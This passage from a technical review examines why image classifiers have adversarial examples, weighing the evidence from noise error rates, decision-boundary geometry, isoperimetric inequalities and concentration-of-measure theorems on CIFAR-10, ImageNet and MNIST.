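A more likely reason is that the attacks missed the nearest errors. Overestimating the distance by 60% would be enough to explain a flip at ten times the attack length, and a search along one straight line could easily be that far off. Such a search finds the nearest error only if the gradient at the original image points at the nearest part of the boundary. On about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack found no error even at length 5. By contrast, Paiton and colleagues optimized each perturbation over many steps and found an error within a distance of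 0.5 for all 100 CIFAR-10 images they studied. Their networks had ten classes, which puts more boundaries near each image, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Sutton and colleagues' attack must have missed the nearest error for some images. In some pairs of classes, they counted a few images that were flipped by noise no longer than the attack, up to 0.26% of the attackable test images in a pair. The tested lengths were about 0.02 apart, which probably contributed. An image 0.002 from the boundary would get a recorded distance of about 0.02, ten times too large. This rounding could account for much of the small share of flips at one or two times the attack length.

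Slight curvature could also produce the excess. If the boundary bent evenly towards the image in every direction, with a radius of curvature of about 130r, 2,000 draws of noise at ten times r would have an even chance of producing at least one error, because noise that large moves so far sideways. But that curvature would also have shortened the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured. Their ratio at m = n/100 would have been about 0.77, but they found between 1.04 and 1.10.

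Measurements by Paiton and colleagues support the same conclusion. They computed the curvature at boundary points close to CIFAR-10 images and averaged it over all directions along the boundary. In ordinarily trained networks this average tended to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bends away from the image. Noise is less likely to cross such a boundary than a flat one.

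Neither group studied the networks that Sutton and colleagues used, and both examined the boundary at distances from the image shorter than the longest noise. The noise in the cat example had a length of 19.4, or about 0.35 per color value on a scale from 0 to 1. Sutton and colleagues passed the noisy images to the network without clipping the values to the valid range, so some inputs were unlike any real picture. The boundary may have a different shape that far from the image.

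Loose attacks are therefore the best explanation for most of the excess on CIFAR-10, where a modest overestimate is enough. The ImageNet result is harder to explain this way, because the attack would have to overestimate r about elevenfold on the 2.5% of images that flipped. A stronger attack on the same networks would test the explanation directly. If it found shorter distances, the measured gap between noise and search would widen.

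### Nearby errors in many directions

Sutton and colleagues concluded from the rarity of flips that the boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions. Paiton and colleagues found many more. For each image, they searched for the nearest error, then repeatedly searched for the nearest error in a direction perpendicular to all those already found. They stopped after finding errors in 50 directions for each of the 100 images.

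A single flat boundary would not allow this. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to such a boundary, so any direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The nine flat boundaries of a ten-class linear classifier would supply at most nine directions. The boundary near these images must therefore bend or fold towards them in some directions, even though it curves away from them on average.

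The distances grew slowly from one direction to the next. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 95%. Perturbations of length 0.1 lowered its accuracy to 51% along the nearest direction and to 84% along the tenth. At length 0.25, accuracy fell to 2% and 10%, and at length 0.5 it was zero along all ten directions. The changes to the images became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction.

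Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within each of these subspaces. The distances increased smoothly as the researchers added dimensions, which counts against the early conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. The averages make this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers left out boundary points outside the valid range of pixel values. In the ordinarily trained network, these made up as much as 60% of the sampled directions.

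Fifty dimensions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and a random perturbation has about 13% of its length within any fixed subspace of that size. Noise of length 10r therefore moves the image by about 1.3r within the 50 dimensions where errors are close. This is slightly more than the distance to the nearest error, so clusters of nearby errors could add to the flips that Sutton and colleagues counted. How much they add is unknown because Paiton and colleagues did not test noise in the full input space.

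### Noise tilted towards an attack

Experiments with 2,000 noise draws may miss rare errors. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) used up to 700,000 draws per image on ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and again counted an image as an error if any draw changed its label. Attacks of the same maximum-norm size still found errors on many more images, and noise found about as many only at large sizes. If all 700,000 draws leave an image's label unchanged, its noise error rate is below about 4 in a million with 95% confidence.

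The noise and the attacks were equal in maximum norm but not in Euclidean length. Rossolini draws a Gaussian vector and rescales it so that its largest coordinate equals the limit. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, so most coordinates change by much less than the limit. At a limit of 4/255, the noise has a length of about 1.3, while an attack can have a length of up to 6.1. Part of the gap between noise and attacks at equal maximum norm therefore comes from the noise being shorter.

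Rossolini then asked how much noise has to resemble an attack before it causes errors. The method starts from a successful attack and takes the unit vector v in its direction. It draws

ξ = κv + z,

where z is a vector of n independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 1, and rescales ξ to the size of the attack. The symbol κ here has nothing to do with curvature. At κ = 0 the perturbation is pure noise, and as κ grows it turns towards the attack. Because z has a length of about √n, the share of the perturbation's length that lies along v is about κ/√(n + κ²).

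Rossolini's reference value is κ = n^(1/4), which is about 20 for a 224 by 224 color image. The tilted noise then has 5% of its length along the attack direction, about 20 times the typical share for pure noise, but is still only three degrees from perpendicular to that direction. This value is a convention, which Rossolini defends by showing that the images most vulnerable to noise tilted this much are still largely the ones most vulnerable to pure noise.

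On 2,000 ImageNet images, PGD with 20 steps and a maximum-norm limit of 4/255 changed ResNet-50's prediction on every image. Noise tilted towards those attacks at κ = n^(1/4) caused errors in 1.5% of draws, averaged over the images. Raising that average to 25% required κ = 244, where more than half of the perturbation's length lies along the attack. When Rossolini limited the Euclidean length to 1 instead, so that noise and attack were equally long, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images and the tilted noise caused errors in 5.3% of draws.

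Weaker attacks than PGD gave directions that worked better for noise. A single gradient step at 4/255 succeeded on only 93% of images, but noise tilted towards its direction caused errors in 9.4% of draws. Rossolini also designed an attack to find such directions, which at each step averages the gradient over ten perturbations scattered around the current direction. It succeeded on 99% of images, and noise tilted towards its directions caused errors in 10.6% of draws. PGD's final direction is evidently not the one that leads most directly into a broad region of errors.

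Rossolini interprets the low rates for PGD as a sign that the attack finds brittle, highly localized failures. The rates alone do not establish this, because a wide region of errors would also produce low rates if it began further away than the noise reaches in that direction. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.5 from an image, everything beyond it is misclassified, and the attack, of length 1, points straight at it. Tilted noise of the same length moves the image only about 0.05 towards the boundary, so practically no draw causes an error.

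Rossolini also cites Fawzi and colleagues for the claim that adversarial directions often exploit highly curved parts of the boundary. But in their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that classifiers are more robust to random noise than to worst-case perturbations because their boundaries are almost flat.

Under weakly tilted noise (κ = 5, with directions from Rossolini's own attack and a limit of 8/255), the images with error rates near 100% were mainly those where the network had given its answer on the clean picture a low probability. Images that it classified with high confidence rarely failed at this setting and made up a significant part of the failures only when κ reached about 50.

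## Whether adversarial examples follow from error rates under noise

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are to be expected, given how often networks err on noisy images. They report that the nearest error a search can find from a clean image is about as far away as it would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate under noise. They also prove that if noise causes errors at a given rate, most noisy copies of an image lie within a calculable distance of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. The theorem does not cover the clean image, whose distance to the nearest error depends on that shape.

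### Distances from clean images

Ford and colleagues tested the claim empirically on three CIFAR-10 networks (trained ordinarily, with noise and adversarially) and two ImageNet networks (trained ordinarily and with noise). For each test image, they found the σ at which Gaussian noise causes errors 1% of the time. They then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be 2.33σ, by the formula r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) with μ = 0.01. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most of the points lay close to the line for a linear classifier. The noise vectors are many times longer than the predicted distance, so the agreement links errors far from the image to errors very near it. They concluded that explaining why errors are so near does not require assuming strange properties of the decision boundary.

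The search is the weak point in the case for the claim that errors are no closer than they would be for a linear classifier. If the search missed the nearest errors, the claim could look true even if it were false.

Noise at σ = 0.08 made the network mislabel 0.1% of copies of the panda photograph mentioned earlier as "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula puts the nearest poodle error 0.246 away, fairly close to the 0.189 found by searching for that label. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a tenth of the predicted distance. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would get that label. Unless the network really failed that often, the indri region is not a half-space, and part of it must extend towards the panda.

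Plotting medians hides individual cases like this one. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, so the plots show any larger distance as 1. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, and its errors were further away than expected from its error rates under noise. The σ that an image tolerates usually rises with the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the σ, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

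### The theorem about noisy images

The theorem is a form of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975. If the noise error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when the error set is a half-space. This is the same expression as in the flat-boundary formula, but the distance now starts from the noisy copy. The general form gives the share of noisy copies that lie within any distance t of an error:

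P(distance ≤ t) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within a distance of 0.23 from an error, at least 90% are within 0.36, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

A half-space is the best case because it has the least boundary for the probability it contains. In the plane, a circle encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter, and for Gaussian noise the half-space plays the part of the circle. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives this fact in its local form, from which the theorem follows in a few steps. Let p(t) be the share of noisy copies within distance t of an error, so that p(0) = μ. A thin layer added around the set raises this share at a rate of at least

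p′(t) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(p(t)))/σ,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Dividing both sides by φ(Φ⁻¹(p(t))) turns the left side into the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(p(t)), which is therefore at least 1/σ. The quantity starts at Φ⁻¹(μ) and must reach zero, the value for half of all noisy copies, by the time t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For a half-space every step is an equality.

The theorem applies to any network but requires Gaussian noise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) places it among several arguments that use Gaussian isoperimetry to connect adversarial examples with errors. Some of these assume that the images of each class follow a concentrated distribution, which is hard to check for photographs. Ford and colleagues avoid this difficulty by applying the isoperimetric inequality to noise they add themselves.

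They also measured how close real networks come to the bound. For each test image they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each, and took the median distance to an error. In all five networks these medians were close to the largest value the noise error rate allows. As before, if the search missed the nearest errors, the true medians would be smaller and further from the bound.

If the networks really are near the bound, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error can increase substantially only if noise causes fewer errors. Adversarial training helped the CIFAR-10 network on noisy images mainly by reducing those errors. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, a median distance above 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. On ImageNet photographs, a change of length 5 can still be almost invisible.

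According to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, a set that nearly meets the bound, with a boundary almost as small as possible for its probability, must also be close to a half-space. "Close" means that the two sets differ only on a region of small probability, but that region can still contain the error nearest to the clean image.

### A shell of errors and a spike of errors

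Two artificial error sets show how loosely μ and r can be related at a clean image. The numbers below are for a CIFAR-10 image and noise with σ = 0.1, which almost always has a length close to 5.54.

Suppose a classifier is right about every input within a distance of 5.71 from the clean image and wrong about everything beyond. The noise vector is longer than 5.71 in 1% of draws, so the error rate μ is 1%. The flat-boundary formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.23, but the nearest one is 25 times as far away. Moving the boundary in to 5.38 raises the error rate to 99%, yet the classifier is still right under every perturbation shorter than 5.38. Errors under noise therefore do not by themselves imply an adversarial example near the clean image.

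Suppose instead that the errors form a cylinder of radius 0.001 that starts 0.01 from the image and points straight away from it. An attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.01. Noise would have to point almost exactly along the cylinder to land inside it, and the chance of that is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ for any σ. A noise error rate too small to measure therefore doesn't imply that the clean image is safe.

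The table adds an intermediate case, in which two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image each contain 0.5% of the noise.

| Error set | Noise error rate μ | Distance from the clean image | Median distance from noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 1% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Two opposite half-spaces | 1% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Distant shell | 1% | 5.71 | 0.17 |
| Thin spike | below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 5.54 |

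All four sets obey the isoperimetric inequality. Among the three with a 1% error rate, spreading the errors around the image puts the nearest error farther from the clean image but closer to its noisy copies. A bound on the noisy copies' distances therefore does not bound r.

Measuring the error rate at several noise levels can reveal a shell or a blunt spike, but the thin spike goes undetected at every σ. As σ rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the half-space's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, while the shell's jumps from practically zero to practically 100%. A blunt spike, such as a cylinder with a radius of 5 that starts 0.01 from the image, contains almost no noisy samples at σ = 0.1 because the noise is too long to fit inside it, but it contains 42% of them at σ = 0.05.

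Ford and colleagues describe a more direct test in their paper's appendix. It used a single CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary network misclassified in about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. They averaged many of the noise vectors that had caused errors. If the errors formed a shell, these vectors would point in all directions and cancel, so adding their average to the clean image would barely change it, and the network would still label it correctly. If the errors filled a half-space, only the components parallel to the boundary would cancel, so adding the average would move the image just past the boundary.

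The averaged point was 0.33 from the image, and the network misclassified it with 55% confidence, as expected just past a boundary. The flat-boundary formula also predicts the nearest error at 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. For this image, then, the errors caused by noise share a direction, and the half-space describes them well.

Spikes are harder to exclude, and learning theorists treat them as a separate problem. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm that competes with the best half-space and should also be robust. Its learning step limits the classifier's sensitivity to noise, which makes the classifier only almost robust. A local corrector then converts this weaker stability into adversarial robustness.

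### Shapes for which the inference works

The implication from noise errors to a nearby adversarial example holds whenever the error set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A plane through the nearest error, perpendicular to the shortest path from the image, then has all the errors on its far side. The error set fits inside a half-space at distance r, so μ ≤ Φ(−r/σ), and therefore

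r ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The nearest error is at least as close as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

If the correctly classified region is convex instead, everything beyond that plane is an error. The inequality then reverses, so a low error rate under noise guarantees that no error lies close to the clean image. The spike is a convex error set and the shell surrounds a convex region of correct answers, so each violates one implication and satisfies the other. Both regions can be convex only if the boundary is flat.

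Real error sets are unlikely to be convex, but the bound weakens only slowly as the number of convex pieces grows. If an error set consists of K convex pieces, at least one of them has an error rate of μ/K or more, so r ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ/K). At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, even a set of a million pieces must contain an error within 0.56 of the clean image. An error set would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ pieces to imitate the shell at 5.71. A network of piecewise linear units has an error set made of finitely many convex pieces, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of units, so the argument does not rule out a shell.

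The two-plane condition of Franceschi and colleagues, described earlier, gives both implications. With the planes at 0.8r and 1.2r in the usual example, r must lie between 0.19 and 0.29. But to support an inference from noise, the condition must hold at distances up to the length of the noise.

### An exception on MNIST and a check on defenses

Ford and colleagues report one exception to the pattern, the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues. It is more robust than an ordinary network to small perturbations, as measured by the maximum norm, but does worse under most of the types of random noise they tried. Under noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. It did better only on randomly warped digits.

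The likely reason is that the network learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, in effect making the image pure black and white. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so small changes rarely move them across the threshold, but Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 often does. If the threshold were halfway between black and white, this noise would turn about 5% of the black pixels white. The network loosely resembles the shell, with distance measured in the maximum norm, because it resists small perturbations but makes many errors beyond that range.

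Ford and colleagues also tested a group of published defenses for ImageNet classifiers, including JPEG compression, denoising, and random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that these defenses left nearby errors in place and only made the gradient useless to standard searches. None of the defenses improved accuracy under Gaussian noise either, so a simple noise test would have given early reason to doubt them. In the conference version, which lists Gilmer as first author, Ford and colleagues propose evaluating defenses by their error rates under noise, which take little compute to measure.

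The test is a useful warning sign because it needs no search for adversarial examples and a defense cannot pass it by hiding the gradient. However, neither passing nor failing is conclusive. The MNIST network would fail despite being more robust to small changes, and a network with spikes in its error set would pass despite being vulnerable.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude that the two are independent. They tested networks trained on ImageNet photographs in five broad classes, using ten common perturbations. Only one of these is Gaussian noise, and the others include blur, rotation, contrast changes and vertical flips. The flat-boundary formula makes no prediction about rotated or flipped photographs, so independence across the whole set would not refute a link between Gaussian noise and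 small adversarial perturbations. It does count against extending that link to robustness in general.

### Fine structure that the inequality misses

A boundary can come close to the isoperimetric bound and still have small bumps and pockets. Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) looked for these in *Heating up decision boundaries* by replacing single noise draws with Brownian motion, a random walk made of very small steps. A Brownian path counts as an error if it touches the error set at any point, whereas a single noise draw counts only if it ends there.

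If the error set is a half-space, a path is exactly twice as likely to touch it as to end in it, because a path that has reached the flat boundary is equally likely to finish on either side. The ratio is higher for an error set with a large surface and little volume. Georgiev and colleagues divide the chance of touching the error set by the set's share of the volume of a ball around the image. For a thin cylinder, the result grows without limit as the cylinder's radius shrinks.

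They tested 1,000 images on a CIFAR-10 network and an MNIST network, and chose each ball so that errors filled 1% of it. Noise training and adversarial training brought the networks closer to the isoperimetric bound, as Ford and colleagues had found. But the ratio from Brownian motion did not settle at its value for a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, the results after either kind of training resembled those for an almost flat surface with a radius of curvature about 12 times the ball's radius. Very high ratios, which indicate spiky errors, occurred for at most 1.3% of images after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after noise training.

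These results show that the half-space picture is only approximately right, since the surface bends slightly but is still close to flat. The measurements would also miss the thin spike. Georgiev and colleagues note that a Brownian path has little chance of hitting even a dense collection of thin needles. When ordinary errors already fill 1% of the ball, one extra needle would hardly change the ratio.

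### Test errors near the true boundary, adversarial errors everywhere

A different objection is that adversarial errors don't resemble ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using artificial images whose correct labels can always be computed. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of parameters. By changing the parameters and recomputing the label, the researchers could estimate an image's distance from the true boundary between the classes, where a crossing appears or disappears. Images near that boundary are hard for people too.

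A network trained on 66 million drawings classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard images. Of the misclassified drawings, 53% lay within the smallest tested distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all drawings. But attacks that changed the pixels by a perturbation of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered accuracy to 12.86%, and they worked about as well on drawings far from the true boundary as on those close to it.

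This rules out the simple idea that adversarial examples are just inputs close to ordinary test errors. It does not contradict Ford and colleagues, whose title refers to test error *in noise*, because a network can make few mistakes on clean drawings, all on hard cases, and still misclassify noisy copies of easy ones.

The next experiment fits their account. Kindermans and Staats retrained the network with noise of σ = 0.08, and its accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.84%. The remaining adversarial errors were mostly on hard images. By the flat-boundary formula, no perturbation of length 0.15 causes an error on an image if noise at σ = 0.08 causes errors less than about 3% of the time. A network trained on 66 million noisy drawings could plausibly reach that rate on most images.

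Kindermans and Staats favor another explanation, that the attack succeeds by producing images the drawing program could never have made. When they searched only among drawings the program could make, by changing the curve's parameters, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. They think noise training works because it makes the perturbed images part of the training data. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the flat-boundary one, because noise training both supplies the missing data and lowers the noise error rate. They accept that the isoperimetric inequality partly explains why PGD is so much more effective than noise of equal length.

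They also warn against expecting the same success on photographs. When the images had 120 by 120 pixels and the perturbation per pixel stayed the same size, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. Their training set was already about 55 times the size of ImageNet and had no label errors.

### Useful features as a cause of both kinds of error

In 2019 the journal *Distill* published a debate about a paper by Ilyas and colleagues, which argued that adversarial examples are "features" and not "bugs". They used "feature" to mean a pattern in the image that helps predict the label, and called a feature non-robust if a tiny change to the image could reverse it. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) restated the main evidence. Ilyas and colleagues had perturbed every training image until a network gave it a particular wrong label, determined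 by its true class, and then stored the image under that wrong label, so the whole collection looked mislabeled to a person.

A new network trained only on this collection still classified ordinary test images well enough to show that it had learned useful information. The training labels did not match the visible content of the images, so that information must have come from the perturbations. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the original network, the new network would have learned nothing that applied to unaltered images.

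Justin Gilmer, a coauthor of Ford and colleagues' paper, and Dan Hendrycks replied that adversarial examples are to be expected from models that make errors under noise, and that researchers should study a much wider range of distortions. Engstrom and colleagues agreed about the wider range. They answered that errors under noise may themselves be a sign that a model relies on non-robust features, whereas most researchers had regarded these errors as a defect that better models would not have.

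The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. In the single-line pictures described earlier, the faint shift in all the pixels is a useful non-robust feature, and it explains why the linear classifier's boundary is where it is. Because the boundary is flat, the noise error rate gives the exact distance to it. Errors under noise predict adversarial examples in this case because both result from the boundary's position, not because one causes the other.

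Useful features are not the only source of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. In another experiment, Nakkiran found that networks became vulnerable only when the training labels contained mistakes or the networks had overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

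### The dimension of class regions

A more recent account, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, is based on the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started with images of pure random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned them to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20. They argue that if a class region fills nearly the whole space, every image must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those more robust to attack had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250.

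Their method may itself produce part of this correlation. The images start with random noise, which varies in every dimension. In a network that is easy to fool, the search stops after a short distance, so the final images keep most of that variation. In a more robust network, the search has to go further and changes the images more. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect the distance it is supposed to explain.

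The high dimension of class regions is compatible with the flat-boundary account, since a half-space also extends in all 3,072 dimensions. But the high-dimension explanation does not predict the right distance to an adversarial example. In the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use, a class region of full dimension lies about 7 units from a random point, whereas attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks need only a few tenths of a unit. The flat-boundary formula predicts distances of about that size, but it takes the noise error rate as given and does not explain why networks have that error rate.

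## Theorems from the geometry of data, and their test on real images

Ford and colleagues' theorem shows that errors lie close to the noisy copies of an image, but it does not cover the clean image. Several theorems from 2018 cover clean images by treating them as random draws from a spread-out distribution. If the images of a class vary in thousands of directions at once, as Gaussian noise does, then even rare errors lie near most of those images. The relevance of these theorems depends on whether real images are spread out this way, and measurements suggest they are not.

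### How a small error set can lie near most data

If data points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and a classifier errs on 1% of them, the errors could form a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, the average distance from a random point to this cap, measured along the surface, is about 1.4. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that contains 1% of it has to come within 0.104 of the equator, and the average distance to an error is only about 0.10. No other error set of the same size is further from the rest of the sphere on average than a cap. By comparison, two random points on the 500-dimensional sphere are typically 1.41 apart in a straight line.

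Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure and describe it with a function α(b). This is the largest share of the data that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of the data. For the 500-dimensional sphere, α(0.104) is 1%.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed how to derive adversarial examples from α for any kind of data. If a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of the data must lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the points further than b from every error would make up at least half of the data, and all but a share α(b) of the data would lie within b of those points. Since the errors make up more than α(b) of the data, at least one error would also lie within b of those points, which is a contradiction. The definition of α then applies to the set of points within b of an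 error, because it contains more than half of the data, and expanding this set again takes in nearly all the rest. On the sphere, with 1% errors, half of the points are within 0.104 of an error and 99% are within 0.21.

### Twenty million samples without an error

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this reasoning on a task simple enough for exact calculation. Half of the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A classifier can do this perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the center with 1.15.

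With n = 500, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so that the true label could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained networks in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

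Their theorem links q, the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, to the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error. That distance is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n,

with equality when the errors form a cap. This is the flat-boundary formula again, with the natural spread of the data, 1/√n per coordinate, in place of added noise. For n = 500, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises the bound only from 0.10 to 0.23.

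Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close real networks come to the bound. They used three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure with a million samples, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest value the theorem allows. A few networks appeared to exceed that value, which is impossible. The likely reasons are sampling noise and a search that did not always find the nearest error.

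The network without sampled errors was further from the bound. With 95% confidence, its error rate on the inner sphere was below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the bound allows errors to be 0.22 away on average, but this network's were 0.18 away. If they had formed a cap at that average distance, about 300 of the 10 million test points would have landed in it. The network made no errors on those points, so its errors occupied much less of the sphere than such a cap would.

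A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be near so many points. It computes a weighted sum of the squares of 500 coordinates and assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all the weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, although well over half of its weights were outside that range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate from the weights, giving 10⁻²⁰ in one part of the paper and 10⁻¹¹ in another. A random point's length is spread almost evenly over the coordinates, so the effects of the out-of-range weights average out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards a coordinate whose weight is too large.

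Training on average loss does not remove such faults and can introduce them. When Gilmer and colleagues started the same network from a perfect set of weights and kept training it, the average loss fell further, but within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. With unlimited training data and an ordinary start, the network did reach a perfect solution, so adversarial examples are avoidable on this task. The theorem makes them unavoidable only for a classifier that errs at a measurable rate.

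### Theorems that start from an existing error rate

Mahloujifar and colleagues need a nonzero error rate too, because their argument expands the error set and an empty set has nothing to expand. In exchange, they assume nothing about the classifier and very little about the data. Their theorem covers every distribution for which α(b) falls off quickly, including a large class called normal Lévy families, for which

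α(b) ≤ k₁·e^(−k₂b²n)

with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. Examples are the uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube, and Gaussian data scaled to a typical length of 1. At a fixed error rate, the perturbation needed to reach nearly all the data shrinks like 1/√n. If the typical length of the data is √n instead, as with unscaled Gaussian data, the same perturbation has a constant length.

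The theorem also covers data whose coordinates are all independent, with distance measured by the number of coordinates that change. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of such data. With n = 3,072 coordinates, an attacker can cause an error on 99% of inputs by changing at most 168 coordinates, or 5.5% of them. With n = 150,528, the attacker needs to change at most 1,177, or under 1%. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that an attacker can find these changes in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with n. Neither result applies directly to images, because neighboring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

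Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaces independence with Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, a condition under which a class concentrates about as strongly as a Gaussian with some standard deviation σ. Gaussian distributions satisfy it, and so do many others with a single smooth peak. If a classifier errs on a share q of the class, then for perturbations of length ε beyond the critical value

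ε₀ = σ√(2 ln(1/q)),

its accuracy on that class is at most e^(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)). At an error rate of 1%, the critical value is about 3σ, and by 6.1σ the accuracy is at most 1%. The average distance to an error is at most 4.3σ.

Here σ measures how much the images of a class differ from one another. For a Gaussian class, it is the standard deviation in the direction where the class varies most. The images of a real class differ mostly along a few directions, such as overall brightness or slant, so σ may be large and the guarantee weak. According to the 2023 survey *It Is All About Data*, MNIST may not satisfy the inequality, although experiments on it showed the sudden drop in accuracy that the theorem predicts.

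Gilmer and colleagues showed that the distance from images to errors depends heavily on how much the data vary in the direction of the errors. For MNIST, they constructed an artificial error set, a half-space at the far end of the direction in which the digits vary most. It contains 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to it is 6.59. A second half-space, along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contains just 0.01% of the digits but is only 0.084 away on average. An ordinary convolutional network that they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were 1.3 away on average. The first half-space shows that an error rate of 1% on MNIST does not force errors to be near most images. The network's errors were close because of where its boundary lay, which a theorem that applies to every classifier cannot explain.

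### Theorems that also cover perfect classifiers

A second approach does not require the classifier to make errors on clean data. It counts an attack as successful if the classifier's prediction changes, so the relevant set contains all images that the classifier labels differently from the original. This set is large even for a perfect classifier. Concentration of measure then implies that most images lie near the edge of the region that shares their label.

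Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes a vector of k independent Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, and turns it into a picture. Smoothness means that moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t, for some constant L. If no class makes up more than half of the pictures, any classifier changes its prediction within a distance η for at least this share of them:

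1 − √(π/2)·e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, the share is 83%. The latent vector typically has length √k, so a distance of 2L is small compared with the length of an image when k is large and the generator is smooth. A classifier is most robust when its boundary is flat in the latent space, and much less robust when it splits that space into many separate regions. The theorem also covers perturbations restricted to images the generator can produce.

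Such a perturbation may move the picture into another class, in which case a changed prediction may be correct. Applied to a perfect classifier, the theorem implies that the true classes lie close together. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi accept this and argue that if people are hard to fool with small changes, no smooth generator with very many latent variables can describe natural photographs.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi compared the bound with trained networks, using a generator with 100-dimensional latent vectors. For CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees that perturbations of at most 10% of the typical picture length can change the labels of at least a quarter of pictures. Changing a quarter of the labels took perturbations of only 0.02% in an ordinary network and 0.2% in an adversarially trained one. The bound therefore allows a classifier 50 times as robust as the better of the two. Part of this gap comes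 from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When they measured distances between latent vectors, which avoids that estimate, the bound was only four to six times the measured values.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dispense with the generator and work with the cube of all possible images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Their theorem applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. It covers an image drawn at random from such a class. With probability at least

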